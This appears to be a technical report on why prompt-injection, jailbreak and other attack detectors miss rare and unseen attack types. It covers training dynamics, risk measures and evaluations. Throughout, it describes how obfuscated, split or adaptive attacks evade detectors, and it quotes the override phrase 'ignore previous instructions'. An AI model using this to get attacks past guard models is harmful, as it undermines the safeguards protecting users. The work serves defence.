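# Why attack classifiers fail on rare attacks, and how multi-objective training balances common and rare ones

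## What does an attack classifier learn from, and how is it scored?

An attack classifier is a machine-learning model that detects attacks while attackers try to evade it. Email providers use such models to catch spam, network operators to spot intrusions, and chatbot companies to screen what users type. Developers usually collect examples of known attacks and train the model until its average error on them is small. The most common kinds of attack count most toward that average, so a model can score well while missing nearly every instance of a rare kind. An attacker who finds out which kind it misses can then use only that kind. Several training methods trade some average accuracy for better worst-case accuracy, and how good they look depends a good deal on which error one measures.

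### Two kinds of classifier

A detector sorts inputs into attacks and harmless inputs. Many recent detectors guard language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions an application's developer gave the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an email with a line telling the assistant to forward the user's files, the detector should flag the email before the assistant acts on it.

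The other kind of classifier has no label for "attack". For example, a model that reads road signs must still read a stop sign as a stop sign after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels. We call this kind a "robust classifier".

The evidence later in this report on prompt injection, jailbreaks and network intrusion concerns detectors, while the evidence on images, which includes most of the work on resisting several kinds of attack at once, concerns robust classifiers. Results for one do not automatically apply to the other. Making a classifier robust usually causes more mistakes on unaltered images, whereas the drawback of a detector is that it flags some harmless inputs. The attackers' limits also differ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that image research usually restricts the attacker to small changes, but the author of a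 malicious program can change it as much as they like provided it still does its damage.

### Training and the decision threshold

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a detector on 4,212 prompts, 2,210 harmless and 2,002 malicious. The malicious prompts included false claims of administrator authority, imitations of system-level syntax, and role-play prompts asking for an unrestricted character. Each of these is an attack type, a group of attacks that share a technique.

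For every prompt the model outputs a probability that the prompt is an attack, and a loss function turns that probability into a penalty. Akhi used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that puts 90% on the correct label incurs a loss of about 0.1; one that puts 1% on it incurs about 4.6. Training then looks for the model weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

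$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model and $\ell$ the loss. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In practice, training takes a small batch of examples (16 prompts in Akhi's case), adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next. The formula doesn't include attack type, so every prompt's loss has the same weight, $1/n$.

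The model outputs a probability, and the system treats an input as an attack when that probability reaches a chosen decision threshold. Akhi set the threshold at 0.5. On a test set of 418 harmless prompts and 811 attacks, the detector flagged 24 of the harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 5.7%, and missed 278 of the attacks, or 34%. Its accuracy of about 75% combines both kinds of error in one figure. A rule that flags every prompt would have reached 66% accuracy on the same test, because 66% of the prompts were attacks. That rule misses no attacks but is useless because it also flags every harmless prompt, so any error rate on attacks should be reported with a false positive rate.

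Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a detector on a language model's internal activations and scored it at two thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 71.2% to 59.5%. To compare detectors fairly, one can fix the false positive rate and compare the share of attacks each detector catches. *PromptShield* (2025) does this at 1%, which changes the ranking. Among the earlier detectors in that comparison, PromptGuard had the best area under the curve (AUC), a common score that pools performance over every possible threshold, but InjecGuard did better at the low false positive rates a deployed system would need.

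Robust classifiers often learn by adversarial training, which replaces each training input with an attacked version of itself. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum stands for the attacker. To approximate it, the procedure starts from the original image, shifts the pixels in a direction that raises the current model's loss, pulls the result back inside $\Delta$ if it has strayed outside, and repeats. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. The method therefore takes the worst case over changes within one attack type, but it still sums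 over the training inputs, as ERM does.

### Three measures of risk

Let $A_k(x)$ be input $x$ after an attack of type $k$. For a detector, $x$ might be a request to reveal a secret, and the types might be the same request in an encoded form or inside a role-play story. For a robust classifier, $x$ is an image and $A_k(x)$ the most damaging alteration that type $k$ allows. Write $e_k(x) = 1$ if the classifier gets $A_k(x)$ wrong and $0$ if it gets it right. The error rate on type $k$ is then the expected value $R_k = \mathbb{E}_x[e_k(x)]$. If type $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of all attacks, the three risks are:

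$$R_{\text{average}} = \sum_k q_k R_k \qquad R_{\text{worst-type}} = \max_k R_k \qquad R_{\text{union}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_k e_k(x)\Big]$$

Each risk measure assumes a different attacker. Average risk is the error against attackers whose mix of attack types is fixed. Worst-type risk is the error against an attacker who has learned which single type works best and always uses it. Union risk is the error against an attacker who picks, for each input, whichever listed type succeeds. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used union risk and an equally weighted average in early experiments on training against several attack types at once.

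Average risk is at most worst-type risk, which is at most union risk. The first inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The second holds because, for any input, if type $k$ succeeds then at least one type succeeds, so $\max_j e_j(x) \geq e_k(x)$. Taking the expectation of both sides gives $R_{\text{union}} \geq R_k$ for every $k$, including the worst one.

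Suppose a classifier faces 100 inputs and two equally common attack types. The first type defeats it on inputs 1 to 20, and the second on inputs 21 to 40. Each type has an error rate of 20%, so average risk and worst-type risk are both 20%. An attacker who can choose the attack type for each input succeeds on inputs 1 to 40, so union risk is 40%. If both types defeated the classifier on the same 20 inputs, union risk would also be 20%. Union risk therefore also depends on how much the failures overlap, which can't be determined from the error rates of each type.

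*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme case of this, with $n$ inputs and $n$ attacks, where each attack defeats the classifier on exactly one input, a different one for each attack. The classifier's error rate under each attack is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, yet an attacker who can choose among the attacks can defeat it on every input. Goodfellow advises taking the maximum error across attacks for each input, and then averaging over inputs.

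Real failures overlap to very different degrees. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of an automated jailbreak method on the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three prompt templates that can be treated as three attack types. The target is the language model, with no classifier in front of it, but the arithmetic is the same. *S2O* (2026) reports results for a robust classifier of small photographs under three ways of limiting how far an attacker may change the pixels.

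| Case | Average risk (equal weights) | Worst-type risk | Union risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, separate failures (the example above) | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, one round of attack (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*) | 20% | 24% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, three rounds | 59% | 69% | 88% |
| Image classifier, three pixel limits (*S2O*) | 55.5% | 62.4% | 62.5% |

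In the image case, the strongest attack succeeded on nearly every photograph that any of the attacks succeeded on, so worst-type risk was a good estimate of union risk. For the language model, worst-type risk was off by half in the first round. Nobody can know in advance how close the two will be, and many detector test sets can't be used to check, because they contain different requests for each attack type rather than the same request under every attack.

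### Why the attacker's choice matters

Average risk treats the shares $q_k$ as fixed, but attackers determine those shares and can change them once they see which attacks get through. How often attackers have used a technique is also a weak guide to how well it works. In the jailbreak contest behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), participants who used one technique at a time most often tried wrapping the request in a harmless-looking context, which they did 51 times. Two techniques they used less often, 41 and 36 times, produced the most successes.

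Attack success rates can rise sharply when attackers adapt to the model they are targeting. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of trials. After a team designed new attacks for that particular model, the best of them succeeded in 81%. In a separate set of five tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. In the contest described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

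The average can also become more misleading as a defence improves. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) covers guard models, which are detectors placed in front of another model, in this case one that accepts both images and text. The mean success rate per attack understated the union by a factor of 3.3 with no defence, and by a factor of 6.8 with one of the strongest combinations of defences. Blocking most of the attacks lowers the mean quickly, but an attacker who can switch between attacks needs only one that still works.

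Worst cases are harder to measure than averages. A few hundred random samples give a decent estimate of an average. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, for which a million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Evaluators therefore have to search for failures, and the worst they find is only a lower bound on how badly the system can fail. For example, a classifier's union risk over ten listed attack types doesn't include its failures on an eleventh.

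### When the average is the right measure

Union risk can be too pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can try every listed type of attack on every input, see the results and keep the best. Goodfellow notes that this assumption can fail because the attacker may have little time, may not know the starting input in advance, or may lose their account after a few suspicious attempts. Even when attackers can choose the best attack, doing so sometimes helps them only a little. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite for attacks on agents, picking the best of four injection prompts for each task raised success by only about 10% over the best single prompt.

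Economics also explains why many weaknesses go unused for years. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* observes that two billion internet users cannot each face a determined personal attacker, because there are far too few attackers. Someone who attacks for money needs the average gain per attempt, failures included, to exceed the average cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who knew the name could get into that account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

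Average risk is the right measure when attackers do not adapt to the classifier, so the shares $q_k$ stay fixed, and when harm is proportional to the number of attacks that get through. If $N$ attacks arrive and each success does harm $h$, the expected total harm is $N h \sum_k q_k R_k$, which is average risk multiplied by a constant. Bulk spam comes close to meeting these conditions, and so does accidental image damage, such as blur or bad lighting, because nobody chooses it. The shares must be those the classifier will meet in use, which may be quite different from those in the training sample. Types that do more harm per success need proportionally more weight.

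Neither condition holds for an assistant with access to someone's files, where a single successful attack may be all the attacker wants. Both also hold less well when software can easily produce and test new variants, since the attacker can then switch attack types with little effort.

### Rare attacks and unseen attacks

A rare attack is a type with few training examples, and an unseen attack is a type with none. Akhi's experiments include both. The first detector's training sample had no obfuscated prompts (malicious instructions in base64 or reversed text, for example), no prompts that split an instruction into pieces for the model to reassemble, and no multilingual attacks, so all three types were unseen. Akhi then added 15 obfuscated and 9 split examples, which made those two types rare. Together they made up about half a percent of the training sample.

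A developer can give a rare attack type more weight in the training loss, but an unseen type contributes nothing to the loss, so there is nothing to reweight. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction based on whether the defender knows all, some or none of the attacks that will occur. They regard partial knowledge as the realistic case for images, since known attacks will remain available and people will invent new ones.

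The line between rare and unseen attacks depends on how finely one divides the attack types. Akhi also tested the detector on encodings absent from the whole dataset, such as the percent-encoding used in web addresses. The result is evidence about unseen attacks if a new encoding counts as a new attack type, but about rare attacks if it counts as a new example of an old type. "Rare" also describes only an attack's frequency in the training sample. An attack that supplied 24 of four thousand examples last month can make up most of this month's traffic if attackers have noticed that it works.

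## Why does minimising average error favour common attacks?

ERM gives every training example a weight of $1/n$, so an attack type counts in proportion to its number of examples. Example counts can be very uneven across attack types. In the jailbreak contest behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, one of seven families of technique (impersonation and fictional scenarios) accounted for 696 dialogues, or 51% of the total, so a detector trained on those dialogues would get about half of its attack examples from that family.

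A model learns an attack type more slowly when that type makes up a small share of the training data. It can still catch up, because the common types contribute less to training once the model handles them. The lag can become permanent for three reasons. First, the model may have too little capacity to cover every type, or the developer may allow too few false alarms for it to do so. Second, the rare type may have too few examples for the model to learn what they have in common. Third, the model may catch the common types with a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data, which leaves little gradient for learning anything else.

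### Each type's share of the gradient

Let $p_0$ be the share of harmless inputs in the training sample, $p_k$ the share of attack type $k$, and $L_k$ the average loss over that type's examples. Grouping the terms of the ERM sum by type gives

$$L(\theta) = p_0 L_0(\theta) + \sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$$

Training changes the model's weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if $g_k$ is the gradient of $L_k$, type $k$ contributes $p_k g_k$, and its share of the total is

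$$s_k = \frac{p_k \lVert g_k \rVert}{p_0 \lVert g_0 \rVert + \sum_j p_j \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

Early in training the model does about equally badly on everything, so the $g_k$ have similar lengths and $s_k$ is close to $p_k$. Akhi added so few obfuscated and split prompts that roughly nine in ten batches of 16 prompts would contain neither kind.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show how this affects training speed in a simplified case where each class has its own weight $w_k$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2$. With step size $\alpha$, the weight after $t$ steps is $(1-\alpha p_k)^t$ times its starting value, where $p_k$ is the class's share of the data. If $\alpha = 1$ and two classes have shares of 95% and 5%, the common class's weight falls to 5% of its starting value in one step, while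 the rare class's weight takes 59 steps. A much larger step size doesn't help, because above about 2.1 the common class's weight overshoots zero by more at each step.

The same work tested this on images of handwritten digits. Half of the data came from 10 classes with about 5,000 examples each, and the other half from about 10,000 classes with five examples each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight, made progress on both. Adam should help less when a rare attack type depends on the same weights as the common types, because the rare type then has no step size of its own.

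Early steps can also make a rare class worse. Write $G_A = p_A g_A$ and $G_B = p_B g_B$ for the contributions of a common class A and a rare class B. A small step against $G_A + G_B$ lowers B's loss only if $G_B \cdot (G_A + G_B)$ is positive, which means

$$1 + \frac{\lVert G_A \rVert}{\lVert G_B \rVert}\cos\varphi > 0$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two contributions. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, derive this condition and show that early in training the ratio of lengths is proportional to the imbalance. At 19 to 1, the condition fails once the angle exceeds about 93 degrees. The step then lowers A's loss and raises B's, a case of gradient conflict. With an imbalance of 60 to 1, their network at first learned only the common class and got every example of the rare one wrong. It began to learn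 the rare class when the common class's gradient had become small.

Their two classes had opposite labels, whereas two attack types share a label. In a detector, the conflict is therefore more likely to arise between a rare attack and the harmless inputs that resemble it, for example between encoded attacks and harmless encoded files.

The rare type's share recovers because of how cross-entropy works. Let $u$ be the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label, and $z$ the score from which it computes $u$. The example's gradient is then

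$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta z$$

The factor $1-u$ is 0.5 for an attack that the model puts at 50% and 0.01 for one that it puts at 99%. Suppose A makes up 95% of the attacks and B 5%, ignoring harmless inputs, and $\nabla_\theta z$ has the same length for all examples. B starts with 5% of the gradient. When the model has reached 99% on A but is still at 50% on B, A contributes $0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0095$ and B contributes $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, so B's share is now 72%. If the model has spare capacity and B's examples contain clear signs that they are attacks, further training will mainly improve the model's predictions on B.

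### Limited capacity or a limited false-alarm budget

When a model cannot cover everything, minimising the average puts its resources where they prevent the most errors. Suppose again that A is 95% of attacks and B is 5%. The developer accepts a fixed number of false alarms and splits that budget between two rules, giving a share $b$ to a rule for A and $1-b$ to a rule for B. A rule with a larger share can flag more suspicious inputs, with diminishing returns. Let the rule for A catch a fraction $\sqrt{b}$ of A, and the rule for B a fraction $\sqrt{1-b}$ of B. Average detection is

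$$D(b) = 0.95\sqrt{b} + 0.05\sqrt{1-b}$$

At the maximum, moving a little budget from one rule to the other changes nothing, so the two slopes are equal:

$$\frac{0.95}{2\sqrt{b}} = \frac{0.05}{2\sqrt{1-b}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{b}{1-b} = 19^2 = 361 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{361}{362}$$

The detector then catches 99.9% of A and 5.3% of B, for an average of 95.1%. B makes up 5% of attacks but gets under 0.3% of the budget, because with square-root returns the budget shares are proportional to the squares of the attack frequencies. Giving B none of the budget would lower the average only to 95.0%. If all attackers switch to B, detection falls from 95.1% to 5.3%.

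The example assumes that no harmless input sets off both rules and that neither rule catches the other type of attack. If the rule for A also caught some of B, the result would be less extreme. B gets some of the budget only because the example uses a square-root curve, where the first small amount of budget brings very large returns. With straight-line returns, giving everything to A would produce the best average. Real detectors usually have one score and one threshold, so the split results from training and nobody chooses it.

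The example also assumes that the developer knows both curves exactly and can always catch more of B by moving budget to it. It therefore illustrates only the effect of low weight, not of a shortage of examples or a shortcut. A developer with nine examples of B might not be able to write a good rule for it at any budget.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that capacity can run short in a similar way. They divided training images into groups by label and one other attribute. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. ERM treats these small groups as it would treat rare attack types. A strong penalty on large weights limited how closely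 the network could fit the training data.

| Dataset and penalty, trained with ERM | Average accuracy, new images | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard penalty | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| CelebA, standard penalty | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |

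With the strong penalty, the network misclassified most of the worst group even in training, though it could have classified more of that group correctly. On CelebA, group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, reached 93.4% accuracy on that group's training images under the same penalty, while average training accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

An attack type's difficulty, as well as its frequency, affects how well a classifier detects it. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with equally many images in each of ten classes. The average accuracy under attack was 51%, but the best class reached 74% and the worst 23%. All ten classes had the same weight, so the difference must come from how hard they are. In the budget example, too, a type's priority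 depends on its frequency multiplied by the extra detection gained from a little more budget, so a type that is both rare and hard is disadvantaged by both factors.

### Too few examples to find the rule

In the two rows of the table with a standard penalty, the network failed in a different way. It correctly classified nearly every training image, including those in the worst group, but only 60% and 41% of that group's new images. It had fitted the rare examples using patterns that did not hold for new images in the same group.

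A detector could do the same with the nine split-instruction prompts that Akhi added. If it recognised only those exact texts, it would have no training error on them but would miss the next attack of that type. It would also have no training error if it had learned to reassemble the pieces and judge the result. Many rules fit nine examples, and most of them would not classify new prompts correctly.

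Sagawa and colleagues use $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ as a rule of thumb for the gap between training and test loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. By that rule, an attack type with 9 examples has a gap about 15 times as large as one with 2,000. The rule is rough, but their results fit its prediction that smaller groups have larger gaps. In one of their Waterbirds models, accuracy fell between training and test images by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest.

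Further training can't repair this once training error is zero. As the model's confidence in every training label approaches 100%, every $L_k$ and $g_k$ approaches zero. The contribution $p_k g_k$ does too, whatever $p_k$ is, so training doesn't move the model from a memorised answer to a general one. Raising the weight of the rare type then has little effect, because it multiplies a $g_k$ close to zero.

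A classifier can need fewer examples of an attack type when its training data includes similar attacks. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers removed one jailbreak type at a time from the training data and tested on it. Detection was nearly perfect for three types in the privilege escalation family because similar prompts remained in the training data.

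The shortage of rare examples also makes the problem hard to detect, and the same researchers could run their test only on the more numerous attack types. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that choosing between models becomes unreliable when the held-out data used to compare them contain very few rare examples. With five such examples, a single correct detection by chance raises the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

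### Shortcuts and gradient starvation

Prompt-attack detectors do learn shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, relied partly on a text's position in the conversation and its formatting. Fomin also found shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

A shortcut can block further learning because the factor $1-u$ applies to the whole example. Once the model recognises an example by one feature, the gradient for every other feature in that example shrinks too. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a small network and a class whose examples all contain one feature, while a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the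 other class, so either is enough to identify an example's class.

The second feature receives gradient only from the fraction $\lambda$, and that gradient dwindles as the network gets better at using the first. Under their assumptions, the response to the second feature never exceeds $\lambda$ times the response to the first. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. An input that contains only the second feature then gets a probability of at most

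$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}}$$

If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples and training stops at 99.99%, the bound is 72%. If it appears in one example in a hundred, the bound is 52%, compared with 50% for an input with neither feature. For a detector, the common feature might be a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and the rarer one might be an encoded passage that appears with it in a tenth of attacks. An attack with only the encoded passage would score at most 72%, which passes a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%.

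The proof relies on strong assumptions about the data and the network's starting weights, including that the two classes separate cleanly. In an experiment that did not rely on these assumptions, the researchers trained a network on photographs of dogs and cats after brightening every dog photograph and darkening every cat photograph. The network correctly classified 100% of new photographs altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing.

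*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the problem more generally, saying that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples, for networks wide enough to behave almost linearly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof concerns the end of training and does not explicitly show gradients shrinking along the way. In a two-dimensional test case, neither training for longer nor switching to Adam made the network use the neglected feature, so this problem differs from the slow progress that Kunstner and colleagues described.

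The paper also offers some evidence that a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain poor accuracy on rare groups. On CelebA, ERM was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate on blond men. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps $1-u$ from vanishing, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% without adding any to the training set, though average accuracy fell to 91.6%. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, which may account for part of the gain.

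Starvation can help when the strongest features predict the label as well in use as in training, because ignoring weaker features keeps the model from fitting noise. It becomes a problem when attackers can drop the feature that the model relies on.

Starvation affects examples that contain the shortcut. A rare attack without it keeps a high loss and a large gradient, but the model may memorise that attack instead of learning the real pattern from it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how in a simulation where the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. The real feature tracks the label in all of them but is weaker, so the model learns it more slowly. When the inputs contain only these two features, the model first uses the shortcut, then switches to the real feature to fit the other 10%, and does well on new inputs. When each input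 also has its own random details, the model uses them to memorise the 10%. Its training loss reaches zero, and it keeps using the shortcut on new inputs. The paper proves this for linear models with very large samples. The shortcut and memorisation together therefore do more harm than either alone.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples, which can be the shortcut rather than the real pattern. In the paper's simulation, the shortcut failed on 300 of 3,000 training examples, so it left less to memorise if the real feature was noisy enough to fail on more than 300. On CelebA, even with extra weight on rare groups, the worst-group error on new images rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for large ones.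 When the simulated groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves that larger models always help the minority in a different theoretical setting, so size is harmful only under some conditions.

Frequency can strengthen a shortcut even when the extra examples add no information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built an image set in which a shortcut was right half the time, then duplicated the images where it was right until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. The network trained on the duplicated set relied more on the shortcut. The model learns the shortcut early in training, and by the time it could unlearn it, the gradients are tiny. In the linear models they analysed,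 the shortcut's relative influence falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving that influence requires squaring the training time.

Batch size may also matter, though theories differ on whether small batches help. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that small batches favour real features, while training on the whole sample at once favours shortcuts. Francazi and colleagues found that small batches make the direction of a rare class's gradient noisier, which slows learning of that class.

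### Overfitting to common attacks, or never learning rare ones

The networks above did well on new examples of the common groups, so they had not overfitted by memorising particular examples of those groups, and more such examples would not have helped much. Early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting, can even make things worse. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training early in their 2019 experiments, worst-group accuracy on new images fell to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while average accuracy stayed above 93% on both datasets.

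To find out why a detector misses a rare attack, a developer can first check its error on the training examples of that attack. If the error is high, the detector never fitted those examples, probably because they carry little weight in the average. If the error is low but the detector misses new examples, it has memorised the training ones. The developer can also remove a suspected shortcut from the inputs and see whether accuracy recovers.

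Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran this test in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. On new images with mixed backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was 94%. The network could recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background. It had been pretrained on a large general image collection, which may explain why it could recognise birds, but they found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

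In a harder test, each image had a simple digit on top and a more complex picture below, and in training either half was enough to predict the label. When the halves disagreed, the network got 0% right in the worst group. In two of three versions, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features could still identify the lower picture accurately. The exception was the version with photographs of cars and trucks, which were much more complex than the digits.

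"Never learned" can therefore mean that the model has the right feature but barely uses it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this reading, attributing most of group DRO's advantage over ERM to better weighting of features in the network's last layer, and little to better features. However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that ERM learns the real feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. If a detector already has the features that identify a rare attack, adjusting its last layer may be enough. Otherwise, it has to learn them from more examples.

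## How far does detection fall on rare and unseen attacks?

A detector that scores close to 100% on familiar attacks may catch nearly all attacks of an unfamiliar kind, or almost none. Most studies of prompt attacks remove a source or an attack type from the training data, so their results are about unseen attacks rather than rare ones. Most of the evidence on rare attacks comes from network intrusion detection.

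### Testing on a source the detector has never seen

Developers usually test a detector on random examples from the same datasets as its training data. Fomin compared this practice with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the detector on all datasets but one and tests it on the remaining one. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections, which hide instructions in an email, document or tool output that a language model will read. The detector was a probe, in this case a logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

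AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the probe ranked 22 times as many pairs wrongly in the second test (8.8% instead of 0.4%). AUC fell by 8.0 percentage points with Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 with Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 with Qwen-3.5-2B. A larger model doesn't necessarily help, since a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B gave a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.910.

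These figures pool the scores of separately trained probes, one for each dataset left out, so part of the gap could come from some probes giving higher scores overall than others. That can't explain the whole gap, because AUC was also poor within some single datasets, where one probe produced all the scores. It ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so a threshold set on familiar data may work badly on a new source even if the probe ranks the new prompts well.

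The size of the drop was hard to predict from the kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks when it used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none when it used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

When Fomin left one jailbreak dataset out of training, other jailbreaks remained in the training data, so the test mostly measured the effect of an unfamiliar source rather than an unfamiliar type of attack. Fomin also left out whole categories, which is closer to a test on unseen attacks.

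| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the rest of the category from the training data made almost no difference, so examples from other sources had evidently taught the probe little about the new one. Same-category examples helped much more with harmful requests, probably because AdvBench and HarmBench produce very similar activations in the model. How much a training example helps therefore seems to depend on how similar it is to the new attack, which its category does not reliably indicate.

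### Withholding attack types

Akhi trained the first detector without any obfuscated, split or multilingual attacks, and it was 75.5% accurate on a test that included all three. The same kind of model scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool. That score is less impressive because 70.1% of the prompts in the random test began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

The harder test also used new documents and wording, which could have caused some of the drop. The results for each type suggest the new documents and wording caused few, if any, of the missed attacks. The table gives the share of attacks caught and includes ProtectAI v2, a public detector that Akhi tested without further training.

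| Attack type | In Akhi's training data | Test prompts | Akhi's detector | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection inside a document | Yes | 190 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Injection after a document | Yes | 133 | 100% | 80.5% |
| Obfuscated | No | 300 | 18.2% | 100% |
| Split into pieces | No | 180 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Other languages | No | 8 | 75.0% | 87.5% |

Akhi's detector caught all 323 attacks of familiar types, even though the documents and wording were new, but only about 45% of the 488 attacks of unseen types. Detection varied greatly among the unseen types. Split prompts may have been easier to detect because their pieces are still readable English, whereas an encoding such as base64 hides every familiar word.

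ProtectAI v2 reached 93.6% accuracy on this test. Its developers started from the same pretrained model as Akhi, so the two detectors differed mainly in their training data. Akhi suggests that ProtectAI v2 did better because its training covered more attack types. This is plausible, since adding just 24 examples of the withheld types to Akhi's training data removed most of the drop.

Two other results weaken the case for broad coverage. The test contained no harmless encoded prompts, so a detector could score 100% on obfuscation by flagging anything encoded. On a separate set, ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 44 of 50 harmless encoded prompts. It also caught only 22 of 60 human-written injections in a public collection and 8% of indirect injections in Fomin's tests. Broad coverage seems to help with the attack types it includes, but ProtectAI v2's training did not make it a good detector of injections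 in general.

### Do shortcuts explain the drop?

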